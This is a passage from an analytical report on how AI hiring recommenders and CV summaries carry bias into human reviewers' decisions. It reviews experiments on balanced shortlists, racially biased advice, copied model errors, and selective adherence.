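Reviewers and recommenders can easily share faulty criteria because vendors often train recommenders on recruiters' past decisions. Parasurama and Ipeirotis give the example of LinkedIn's recruiting tool. LinkedIn can see whom recruiters chose but not how well those people did the job.

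The exception also fails if the recommender removes people for reasons unrelated to merit. In the bookkeeper's case, the older applicants who get through are those who happen to use the newer terms. There is no particular reason to expect them to be better at payroll than the older applicants it removed, so a fair reviewer would pick them at the ordinary rate and the gap would remain.

### Balanced shortlists

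One remedy is to balance the shortlist and let the reviewer choose from it. Several employers have adopted such rules, including the National Football League, whose Rooney Rule requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coaching jobs.

Early evidence was fairly encouraging. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 online participants to recommend four of eight candidates to a friend. The researchers covered 14 occupations and assigned the candidates' genders at random, so that men and women were equally qualified. When half of the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten of the occupations, including plumbing, where women are 3.5% of the workforce, and orthopedic surgery, where they are about 5%.

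In the other four occupations, a balanced list didn't produce balanced choices. Women got 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, but 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. The strongest preference was for women as obstetrician-gynaecologists. Of 100 participants with a balanced list, 16 chose four women, when only one or two participants would have done so by chance. Changing the list to 25% or 75% women didn't remove the preference. The researchers concluded that a balanced list can correct for a shortage of women among the candidates but not for a reviewer's firm ideas about who should do a job.

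However, the random assignment leaves out the uneven applicant pools found in most real hiring. Peng and colleagues invented their candidates, so they could fill half of a plumbing shortlist with women without lowering the standard for anyone. An employer with few female applicants would have to go further down its ranking of women than of men to do the same.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis show why this matters even if the hiring manager is unbiased. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, with the same spread of ability, and the employer wants a shortlist of 20. The top 20 applicants would be about 14 men and 6 women, while a balanced list would have the top 10 men and the top 10 women. If the manager ranks people exactly as the screening tool does and hires the best 10 from the balanced list, those will be about 7 men and 3 women, all of whom were also in the overall top 20. The four women added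 to balance the list rank below the top 20, so the manager hires none of them.

If the manager's judgements were unrelated to the tool's, the women added to balance the list would look as good to the manager as anyone else, and about half of the people hired would be women. The stronger the correlation between the two sets of scores, the less a balanced list raises the share of women hired. A manager who agrees with the tool about merit cancels out changes to the bar, whether or not those changes were fair, which is also why a good reviewer can undo an unfairly high bar.

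To estimate how much this matters in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict which applicants the technology companies' screeners passed and another to predict whom the hiring managers then chose. They compared the two models' scores for each job and simulated the effect of a balanced shortlist on jobs where fewer women than men applied. "Finalists" are applicants who get past the first interview.

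| Type of job | Correlation between screener and manager | Women among applicants | Women on balanced shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service and account management | 0.44 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

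Without the balanced list, women would have been 31% of finalists overall. The list raised their share by 10 percentage points, about half of the increase it had made to their share of the shortlist. The paper calls this modest, though it is a third more women than there would have been without the list. A balanced shortlist would barely change who is hired if the correlation were close to 1, but none of these averages is.

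Differences between job types also seem to depend less on correlation than the paper suggests. Finance and legal jobs started with the same share of women, and finance ended up slightly higher despite its higher correlation. Engineering's low result mostly reflects its low starting share. In the researchers' own statistical analysis of 254 postings, raising the correlation from the legal average to the finance average lowers women's share of finalists by about 3 percentage points, while a 10-point lower share of women among applicants lowers it by about 10.

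These finalist shares come from putting each job's estimates into the model, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it. The correlations are also uncertain, because both prediction models use only CVs and job details, while a real manager also learns from the interview. If interviews make managers agree less with the screeners than the estimates imply, balanced shortlists would work better than the table shows.

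The results give good reason to be careful about blaming managers. In the simulation, women fall from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of finalists, which means the manager passes them at about 0.7 times the rate for men. An auditor who looked only at that stage would suspect discrimination, although the simulated manager applies the same standard to everyone. Across both stages combined, men have the lower selection rate.

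Parasurama and Ipeirotis's alternative also puts equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist, but chooses them differently. It uses a second model to predict how the manager will rate each applicant. It then selects applicants with high screening scores while keeping the predicted manager ratings of the men and women as close as possible. This brings in women whom the manager is likely to rate highly but whom an ordinary screening tool would have passed over. In simulations against six other methods, it produced the highest share of women among hires.

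More generally, they recommend a tool that predicts job performance well but whose assessments of candidates differ from the manager's. Two accurate assessments provide more information when they don't repeat each other, so such a tool should also improve the quality of hires. Training a tool to copy managers' past choices does the opposite, because it makes the tool's assessments correlate as closely as possible with the manager's.

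The alternative shortlist caused only a small loss of quality in the simulations, but the researchers generated the quality scores artificially and had no data on how well people performed after being hired. They also assumed that managers would judge candidates the same way after the rule came in. A manager who knows that the list is balanced by design might start to doubt the women on it. Many managers also expect a screening tool to pick the people they would have picked, so an employer may have trouble persuading them to use one designed to pick differently.

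## How a recommendation changes the reviewer's choice

When a recruiter opens an application, the AI's recommendation often appears beside it. A biased recommendation can affect who gets an interview, even if the recruiter has every candidate's CV.

Suppose the 54-year-old bookkeeper gets through the first cut for the payroll job. The software still scores her too low, at 40 out of 100. A recruiter who read her CV without seeing the software's score would give her 70, enough for an interview.

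Seeing the score could change this in several ways. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a recently seen number. The recruiter starts from 40, decides the CV is better than that, and settles on 55. The recruiter has corrected the software's score in the right direction, but only halfway, so the bookkeeper misses out.

The score can also affect which parts of a CV the recruiter focuses on. A recruiter who sees a low score may expect a weak candidate and read the CV looking for faults. The recruiter might notice that the candidate's last software certificate is from 2011, but skim the paragraph about how she moved 300 people onto a new payroll system. If the score had been 90, the same recruiter might have read that paragraph more closely.

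The score can also break a tie. The recruiter has one interview place left and uses the software's ranking to choose among three people who seem about equally good. This can happen without any change in the recruiter's opinion of the bookkeeper.

Finally, the score saves work. A recruiter with a meeting in ten minutes may pick the five applicants with the highest scores and barely look at the other applications.

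The employer's records would show a low score followed by a rejection whether the recruiter anchored on the score or relied on it for lack of time. The cause matters because hiding the score until the recruiter has rated the CV might prevent anchoring but wouldn't help a recruiter who has no time to rate it. Most experiments also record only the final choice, so they show how far advice moves people more clearly than they show why.

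### An experiment with racially biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when AI recommendations favour one race. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 528 of them. Each participant acted as a recruiter in four rounds. In each round, they saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to read them and pick three people to interview before the CVs disappeared.

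Four of the five candidates were suitable for the job. Two were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and for each job the researchers used the four that a separate panel had rated most alike. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled each man's race. The fifth candidate had a CV for a different job. The researchers took choosing him as a sign of inattention and dropped the 345 rounds, out of 2,300, in which participants did so. They dropped another 429 because of an error in some early recommendations, which left 1,526.

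The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs with average pay above $110,000, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner. The other eight were low-status jobs that paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher. Each participant saw only one of the two types.

The researchers simulated the AI's advice by deciding which candidates got a green tick and which a red cross. The first round had no advice, and the other three came in random order. One had neutral advice, with ticks for one White and one non-White candidate. Another had severe bias, with ticks for both candidates of one race and nobody else. The remaining round had moderate bias. To set its level, the researchers had three language models rank CVs for the same jobs and copied the White candidates' share of the top 10%, which averaged 73.7% for high-status jobs. They also tested the reverse, giving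 non-White candidates the same advantage.

In every usable round, the participant picked three of the four suitable candidates, so each selection had two people of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often White candidates were in the majority. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Pass-through uses the round without advice as the baseline.

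| Jobs | Advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | None | – | 49.3% | – |
| High-status | Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | – |
| High-status | Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 1.05 |
| High-status | Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| High-status | Moderate, for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 1.06 |
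| High-status | Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| Low-status | None | – | 41.4% | – |
| Low-status | Neutral | 50.0% | 53.7% | – |
| Low-status | Moderate, for White candidates | 76.5% | 70.4% | 0.83 |
| Low-status | Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 84.8% | 0.74 |
| Low-status | Moderate, for non-White candidates | 23.5% | 22.7% | 1.04 |
| Low-status | Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 13.8% | 0.67 |

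For high-status jobs with moderate advice in favour of White candidates, for example, pass-through is (75.0 − 49.3) ÷ (73.7 − 49.3), or about 1.05. The 1.3-point difference between participants and the AI is well within the range of chance, so it isn't evidence that participants exaggerated the bias. With severe advice, pass-through was about 0.81, meaning that participants' choices reflected about four fifths of the AI's bias.

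Participants also followed the advice about as closely when it favoured non-White candidates as when it favoured White candidates. For high-status jobs the two effects were almost equal in size, so participants don't seem to have been using the AI to justify a preference they already had.

These results can be converted into impact ratios. When the advice was severely biased toward White candidates for high-status jobs, participants picked both White men in 90.4% of rounds and one of them in the rest. They therefore selected White candidates 95% of the time and non-White candidates 55% of the time, a ratio of 0.58. The ratio is 0.71 with moderately biased advice and about 1 without advice. It could not have fallen below 0.5 even if participants had always followed the advice, because there were only two White candidates and the third pick had to come from the other suitable pair.

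The results for low-status jobs are less certain. Participants favoured White candidates 41% of the time without advice and 54% of the time with neutral advice. This gap could be chance, but it leaves some doubt about which round is the right baseline. The no-advice round always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison. The choice of baseline makes little difference, though, because using the neutral round for low-status jobs gives pass-through values between 0.67 and 1.03, almost the same range as in the table. For these jobs, all of the severe effects were statistically significant, but some of the moderate ones were not.

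The paper labels advice "congruent" or "incongruent" without naming the group it favours, which makes the results easy to misread. For high-status jobs, congruent advice favours White candidates at both levels of bias. For low-status jobs, severe congruent advice favours non-White candidates, in line with the stereotype that associates them with such work. But moderate congruent advice favours White candidates, because the real language models did so for low-status jobs too. People followed the congruent advice for low-status jobs at both levels of bias. The results differ, at 70.4% for moderate bias and 13.8% for severe bias, because the advice favoured different groups, not because people rejected severely biased advice.

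### What the 90% figure means

Press reports usually reduce this experiment to one number, 90%. Norton (2026) uses it in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. SightsIn Plus attributes it to hiring managers who received moderately biased advice, but the likely source, the University of Washington's news article, reports that choices "followed the AI picks around 90% of the time" when the bias was severe.

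The participants were members of the online public. When the AI was moderately biased, they favoured its preferred group 70% to 77% of the time. The rate reached 90% only with severe bias and high-status jobs. People without advice favoured White candidates in about half of the rounds, so at the 90% rate the advice changed the outcome in roughly 41 rounds out of 100.

The 90% figure is the probability that a participant picked both of the recommended men, not the rate at which people accepted individual recommendations. With severe advice, the AI recommended two candidates but the participant had to pick three, so everyone had to choose at least one person the AI had rejected.

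Norton also writes that, according to the researchers, biased advice changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate. The paper contains no such finding. Wilson and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate the candidates, so they couldn't have measured such a change. Participants may have thought throughout that all four men were suitable, and used the ticks to decide which one to leave out.

### People who distrusted the advice

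After the last round, about 53% of participants rated the quality of the advice they had seen as good, 40% as fair and 8% as poor. The advice still influenced many of those who rated it poor. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated it poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than people without advice.

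The 45-point shift may be based on only about ten people. About 42 participants rated the advice poor, and they were divided between high- and low-status jobs, then again by the direction of the bias. The result also comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers were looking for patterns to test later.

Only about 80 participants (15%) called the advice unimportant. Their choices changed by an average of 4 points when severely biased advice matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people recognise stereotypical bias more easily and so discount it. If they are right, the same person could be a fairly good check on one biased tool but a poor check on another.

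Hiring experience, familiarity with AI and racial attitudes did not help predict how people responded to the advice. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task may have made their choices somewhat less stereotyped.

### Why equally good candidates matter

The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real hiring is that participants could follow the advice without making a bad choice. They had to leave out one of four suitable candidates who were about equally qualified, so a tick was as good a reason as any for choosing among them. Someone who cared only about finding capable people could have followed the advice every time.

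It is hard to tell strong influence from weak influence using pass-through, the share of the AI's bias that carries over into the reviewer's choices. Suppose a reviewer is choosing between a White candidate and a Black candidate, and the AI's recommendation adds 5 points to a candidate's score on the reviewer's 100-point scale. The AI always recommends the White candidate. If the two candidates otherwise always seem equally good to the reviewer, the White candidate wins every time instead of half the time, so pass-through is 1 even though the recommendation adds only 5 points.

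Now suppose the reviewer's own ratings of the two candidates differ by up to 20 points in either direction, with every gap equally likely. The recommendation changes the choice only when the reviewer rates the Black candidate higher by less than 5 points, which happens in one pair out of eight. The White candidate wins 62.5% of the time, and pass-through falls to 0.25, even though the reviewer gives the AI the same weight in both cases.

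A pass-through of about 1 in this experiment shows that people use the advice when they have little other information. It doesn't show that they would pass over a clearly better candidate because of a red cross. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much worse the recommended candidates were and see when people stopped following the advice.

But near-ties are common in real hiring, especially around the cut-off. *Better Together* (2025) describes an employer whose CV scores bunched near the maximum, so they did little to separate the candidates. When recruiters also received a report from an AI interview, the candidates they shortlisted were substantially more likely to pass a later interview with a manager who didn't know which group they came from. The study examined candidate quality, not bias, but it suggests that recruiters rely on AI information to separate candidates who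 look alike on paper, as the candidates in Wilson and colleagues' study did.

The participants were also unlike most reviewers. The largest group, 39%, reported a little experience hiring or managing employees. They would never have to work with the people they chose or explain a decision to a rejected applicant. They were told the study examined whether new AI tools behave like human decision-makers and save time, which may have encouraged some of them to take the advice seriously.

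"Moderate" may be too mild a word for the bias. If an AI draws 73.7% of its recommendations from one of two equally large and equally qualified groups, the impact ratio is 26.3 ÷ 73.7, or 0.36. The average ratio for Black applicants in the pymetrics data was 0.84. The moderate figure was based on models that compare the text of a CV with the text of a job advert. These models ranked White names significantly higher than Black names in 92% of tests. The newer chatbots that Gao and colleagues audited had much smaller gaps, mostly in the other direction.

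People would probably follow a smaller bias at least as closely, because it is harder to notice. Pass-through was clearly higher with moderately biased advice than with severely biased advice for three of the four combinations of job type and favoured group, and higher by a smaller margin for the fourth. But the experiment didn't include a small bias, and nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

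### When some of the advice is wrong

An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), used questions with right and wrong answers. The researchers took real professional biographies from the web and removed the names as far as they could, but left words such as "she". Each online participant saw eight biographies and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation, such as surgeon, from among four others who worked in a similar one, such as physician. Each group of four had equal numbers of men and women. The experiment used 200 sets of biographies for each of six occupations, which made 9,600 classification tasks.

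Some participants worked alone, and others saw labels from one of three models. The first was a "bag-of-words" model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. The second was a neural network, which combines the words in ways that are harder to trace. The third chose labels at random. The screen looked the same for every model and showed only the labels, without explaining them or how the model worked.

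Averaged over the six occupations, people working alone correctly identified 57.5% of those in the target occupation, compared with 85.2% for the neural network and 82.8% for the bag-of-words model. People with help from the neural network reached 65.7%, and people with help from the bag-of-words model reached 71.5%. Pass-through was therefore about 0.30 of the neural network's advantage over people working alone and 0.55 of the bag-of-words model's. Both values are much lower than those in the experiment on race. The two experiments measure different outcomes, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but people probably rely on advice less when the biographies give them reasons of their own.

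The team using the less accurate model was therefore more accurate, but it also had larger gender gaps. The next table gives, in percentage points, the share of women whom each person, model or pair correctly identified, minus the share of men. A positive number favours women, and † marks a statistically significant gap.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words |
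|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Paralegal | +9† | +11† | +3 | +23† | +15† |
| Physician | −2 | +9† | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7† | −3 | −16† | −16† |
| Professor | +2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Teacher | +10† | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

People who used the neural network had no significant gender gap in any occupation. Those who used the bag-of-words model favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons, as the model itself did. Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced people's bias and the bag-of-words model increased it. They describe the neural network as having no significant bias, but their results show three significant gaps for it. For paralegals, people alone and the neural network alone both favoured women by about 10 points, but when people used the network the gap was only 3 points. This could happen if people and the network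 make different mistakes and correct some of each other's.

Much of this may also be noise. Each of the 200 sets had two women and two men from the target occupation, so every gap is based on about 400 people of each sex. By a rough calculation, a fall from 9 points to 3 has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the neural network reduced anyone's bias. The evidence for a difference between the two models is stronger. For both paralegals and surgeons, people's gaps were 12 or 13 points larger with the bag-of-words model than with the neural network, which is more than chance would usually produce.

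Some of the 16-point gap in favour of male surgeons among people who used the bag-of-words model may have come from the participants themselves. People who saw random labels favoured male surgeons by 13 points, even though the labels had no significant gap of their own. The paralegal result is a better example of a model passing on its bias. The gap rose from 9 points for people alone to 15 with the bag-of-words model, a pass-through of 0.43, but was only 7 points for people who saw random labels.

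### How often people copied mistakes

Peng and colleagues also found that participants agreed, on average, with 76% of the bag-of-words model's wrong labels, 62% of the neural network's and 62% of the random model's.

To know how much influence this represents, one needs to know how often people would have made the same mistakes on their own. The paper doesn't report that, but its other results are enough to work it out. If people working alone are right with probability *h*, agree with a model's labels with probability *g*, and the model is wrong with probability *w*, then:

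chance of making the model's mistake unaided = ½ + (*g* − *h*) ÷ 2*w*

For the bag-of-words model, this is 0.5 + (0.5625 − 0.575) ÷ (2 × 0.172), or about 46%. The same calculation gives 45% for the neural network's mistakes and 43% for the random model's. Seeing the wrong label therefore added about 30 percentage points for the bag-of-words model, 17 for the neural network and 19 for the random model.

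People followed the random model's labels even though they contained no information. Their average accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.5% to 56.5%, because the labels were right about as often as they were wrong and so pushed people towards correct answers as well as incorrect ones. An employer that checked only whether its recruiters' accuracy had changed would wrongly conclude that they were ignoring the software.

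Peng and colleagues suggest that people copied the bag-of-words model more because its choices are easier to understand. A model that goes by single words may take a biography that mentions operations and hospitals for a surgeon's, and perhaps a hurried reader would too. The calculation above counts against a simple version of this idea, because people working alone made the two models' mistakes about equally often. The bag-of-words labels may have seemed plausible only once people saw them. This remains a guess, since no participant saw an explanation or had to give one.

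The models are old and much simpler than current ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Still, people may adopt more of one tool's mistakes and bias than another's, even when the two tools have similar accuracy and look the same on a recruiter's screen. An employer can't find this out by testing the tools without the people who use them.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

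Together, the two experiments give good evidence that advice changes people's choices when they have weak reasons of their own. This best fits the explanation that people use advice to break ties. Wilson and colleagues created near-ties on purpose, and Peng and colleagues' participants did only slightly better than chance without help, so many of the biographies must have seemed like toss-ups.

Neither experiment can rule out anchoring, though. A participant who sees a red cross might form a lower opinion of the candidate and never feel there was a tie to break. To distinguish anchoring from tie-breaking, researchers could ask people to rate each candidate before and after seeing the advice, or show different people different scores for the same CV. In both experiments, participants saw the advice together with the documents, as a label without a number. The bookkeeper example, in which a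 score lowers a recruiter's rating from 70 to 55, is therefore an inference from how people behave in other settings.

The evidence on attention is also indirect. Wilson and colleagues don't report which CVs people read or for how long, so we can't distinguish a participant who ignored the men with red crosses from one who read every CV in full. The best clue from hiring is the ranked-list experiment by Fabris, Rus and colleagues, in which people picked more candidates from the bottom half of a list when they could see full profiles without clicking. This suggests some lower-ranked candidates lose out because nobody looks at them closely. But the experiment used ranked lists, and recruiters may react differently to a warning label.

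Neither experiment tested the effect of time pressure. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant the same four-minute limit because it allowed about a minute for each suitable candidate, which they considered realistic. We can't tell from their results whether participants with twenty minutes would have followed the advice less. Peng and colleagues asked all their participants to spend five to ten minutes on eight biographies.

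*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that candidate lists on a real recruitment platform were fairer to men and women when recruiters deliberated more. This fits the idea that effort protects against bias, but recruiters may deliberate more over some vacancies than others, and those vacancies may differ in other ways.

### When the AI writes the summary

A language model can also write a short description of each candidate for the reviewer, which gives a biased tool more direct influence. A recruiter who sees "low" next to a CV can still read the CV and disagree, but a recruiter who reads only a summary cannot tell what it leaves out. Suppose the bookkeeper's CV describes how she moved 300 people onto a new payroll system, and the summary calls her "a dependable team member with long payroll experience". Nothing in the summary is false, so the recruiter would have no reason to check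 it.

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' summaries of CVs change with the candidate's apparent race or sex. They gave six models the same CVs under names typical of Black or White women and men, sometimes adding clubs or awards that suggested the same group. They then automatically scored the summaries for features such as reading ease, positivity and how much regard for the candidate the wording conveyed. A check with personnel staff suggested that these scores were a reasonable proxy for human readers' preferences.

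The researchers found meaningful differences by race up to 20% of the time, compared with 3% for sex. On average, Mixtral 8x7B was the worst model for race, at about 17%, while all of the models were at or near zero for sex.

The researchers ran many statistical tests, each comparing a whole set of summaries on one feature. The 20% is the highest share of tests that found a significant difference. It is not the share of candidates who got a worse summary, though the researchers treat it that way when they describe a worst case in which 20% of the remaining candidates come across less well. A significant test could reflect a small difference spread over hundreds of summaries, and the direction of the difference also matters.

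Summaries can also pass on bias that was already in the CV. In the study by Keita and colleagues that found higher salary estimates for men, the models also wrote a short recommendation for each candidate. In all five models' recommendations, the share of warm adjectives was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the share of adjectives that suggest drive or leadership was 0.3 to 2.1 points lower. Most of this difference came from the CVs, in which the researchers had deliberately described the women in warmer terms.

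Removing the planted words from the recommendations shrank the differences sharply and in several cases eliminated them. When men and women were given the same descriptions, with only the names, titles and pronouns changed, the wording rarely changed by a detectable amount. One model, DeepSeek, was a partial exception and kept most of its difference in warmth when it played an ordinary recruiter. So the main danger here seems to be that models repeat stereotyped language. If a woman describes herself as "supportive", perhaps because people have always described her that way, the word may take up more of a three-sentence recommendation than it did of her two-page CV.

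Research on this is growing, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) also examines how names affect the evaluative framing of summaries, but the effect on the people who read them still needs study. Seshadri and colleagues reasonably assume, but do not test, that a less favourable summary makes an interview less likely. Keita and colleagues had no human readers. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by giving recruiters different summaries of the same candidate, with a link to the full CV, and recording which summaries lead to an interview and how many recruiters open the CV.

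## How reviewers' own preferences affect which advice they follow

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased advice about equally closely, whichever race it favoured. But many recruiters have views about who suits a job, and they may show *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it agrees with their own beliefs or stereotypes. For example, a recruiter who thinks older people struggle with new software may accept a low score for a 54-year-old bookkeeper at once but question the same score for a 30-year-old.

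### Three ways of responding to advice

Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply for similar jobs. The recommender gives each applicant a yes or a no, and the reviewer accepts or overrides each answer. The numbers in the table are invented. "Advice that favours men" means a yes for a man or a no for a woman.

| Pattern | AI says yes to | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer selects | Gap in the AI's advice | Final gap |
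|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform deference | 60 men, 40 women | 10% of all advice | 58 men, 42 women | 20 points | 16 points |
| Selective adherence | 60 men, 40 women | 10% of advice that favours men, 30% of the rest | 66 men, 34 women | 20 points | 32 points |
| Overriding fair advice | 50 men, 50 women | 10% of advice that favours men, 30% of the rest | 60 men, 40 women | 0 points | 20 points |

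The deferential reviewer passes on most of the AI's bias. The few overrides narrow the gap slightly, because men have more yeses to lose.

The bottom two rows show the same reviewer working with a biased AI and a fair one. With the biased AI, the gap in final decisions is larger than the gap in the AI's recommendations. With the fair AI, the final gap falls to 20 points. This reviewer overrides 18% of the biased AI's recommendations and 20% of the fair AI's, about twice as many as the deferential reviewer. An employer that took frequent overrides as a sign of careful review would therefore wrongly trust this reviewer more than the deferential one.

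### Why agreement can be misleading

A reviewer can agree with some advice more often than other advice while giving all of it the same weight. Suppose a reviewer is choosing between a man and a woman with equally good CVs and, without AI, picks the man 60% of the time. An AI recommendation raises either candidate's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points. The reviewer then picks the man 70% of the time when the AI recommends him, and the woman 50% of the time when it recommends her. The reviewer follows the advice more often when it favors the man, even though it has the same effect for both candidates.

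A reviewer who picks the man 60% of the time without advice, and who discounts unwelcome advice, might pick him 76% of the time when the AI recommends him and 58% of the time when it recommends the woman. If the AI is fair and recommends each of them half of the time, this reviewer picks the man 67% of the time overall, so the advice increases the existing bias. A reviewer who gives all advice equal weight still picks the man 60% of the time overall, so the advice leaves the bias unchanged.

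To tell these two people apart, researchers need to know what each would have chosen without advice. Not every experiment on selective adherence measures this.

### Risk scores in court

Some of the early evidence concerns scores that judges in US criminal courts may see, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) summarises experiments in which Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to read details of arrests and predict the risk themselves, with or without a score. Participants relied on the score more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a White defendant as low-risk, a pattern Green and Chen called "disparate interactions".

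Stevenson (2018) found a similar pattern in Kentucky court records, where judges were more likely to accept low scores for White defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. Real cases differ in ways that a score doesn't capture, so this is weaker evidence of prejudice than an experiment would be. In another experiment, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), people didn't significantly change their predictions in response to a score, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy or told them how accurate the score was.

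### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), then in a full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to work out as many simple sums as possible, then played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured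 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals in the two countries, about half from human resources and half from banking, each chose between two applicants 12 times. The HR staff chose whom to hire to do the sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one.

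Before choosing, all the professionals said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. On average they rated gender the least important characteristic. Men were preferred by 51% and Germans by 60%, although Italian professionals tended to favour Italian applicants.

The experiment gave participants a clearer view of the AI's bias than most real recruiters get. The researchers told people with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told people with the fair AI that relying on it would avoid this. Participants also saw how much weight their AI gave to each characteristic and a breakdown of the grades for every pair of applicants. For example, a man might have two plus signs beside "Male" while the woman next to him had two minus signs beside "Female".

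Participants followed both AIs about equally, but not very much. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The warning about discrimination therefore had no visible effect on how often people followed the advice. Part of the reason may be that participants earned more if they picked good performers. The generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests (91% against 85% for hiring), so participants had a financial reason to accept gender as a clue. Interviews with 13 volunteers after the experiment suggest another reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer, didn't want to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer instructions on when to override an AI.

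### How weak compliance can carry bias

Participants followed the advice little, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

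Even advice with so little influence could reverse a preference. Suppose participants choose between a man and a woman in 1,000 pairs and, without AI, pick the man 48% of the time. The AI recommends the man in 800 pairs and the woman in 200, and each recommendation makes participants 5 percentage points more likely to pick the recommended candidate. They then pick the man in 53% of the 800 pairs and 43% of the 200, or 510 times in all. Their slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men, even though they agree with the AI only 54% of the time.

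The effect of biased advice depends on how far it moves reviewers' choices on average. If an AI favours men in most pairs, even a small effect on each choice adds up, and an agreement rate near 50% doesn't mean that reviewers are correcting the bias. Weak compliance does limit the harm. In this example, the impact ratio for women is 0.96, and pass-through is 3/32, or about 0.09, compared with 0.67 or more in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

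The EU Policy Lab, the Commission team that ran the study, concluded in a 2025 news article that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim. But the professionals agreed with the strongly biased generic AI only slightly more often than chance, so their decisions must have been much less biased than the AI's alone. They removed most of its bias by ignoring most of its advice, including the useful part.

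The effect of the fair AI is harder to explain. Its grades didn't depend on gender, so a small shift towards the people it graded highly should have left most of the participants' preference for women in place. Perhaps seeing gender marked as irrelevant made participants pay less attention to it. The effect could also be partly due to chance, since a gap that "disappears" in a statistical analysis may only have become too small to detect.

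### Did participants follow advice selectively?

The researchers also tested an argument they credit to Khan (2023), that a fair AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman's work would be worth 7 and a man's 6, and the employer will hire a woman only if she is better by at least 2. An accurate AI shows that she is better by 1, so the man gets the job. Without AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire her. A misjudgement in the other direction wouldn't hurt her, because she would have lost anyway, so she has a better chance of being hired without the AI.

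Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that participants were more likely to follow AI advice when it matched their own preferences. If they had been, their preferences should have affected their choices more with an AI than without one. Participants who said they preferred men, for example, did choose men more often, but the effect of preferences was about the same with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

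This also makes part of the researchers' conclusion hard to accept. They write that participants followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched their preferences, and overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they liked. Both statements would also be true of people who gave all advice equal weight, like the reviewer above who followed 70% of the advice for men and 50% of the advice for women. The experiment shows that professionals' preferences still affect their decisions when the advice is fair, but not that they give more weight to advice they like.

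Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low compliance as *algorithm aversion*, which means ignoring an AI's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Participants' earnings support this interpretation, since most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who didn't.

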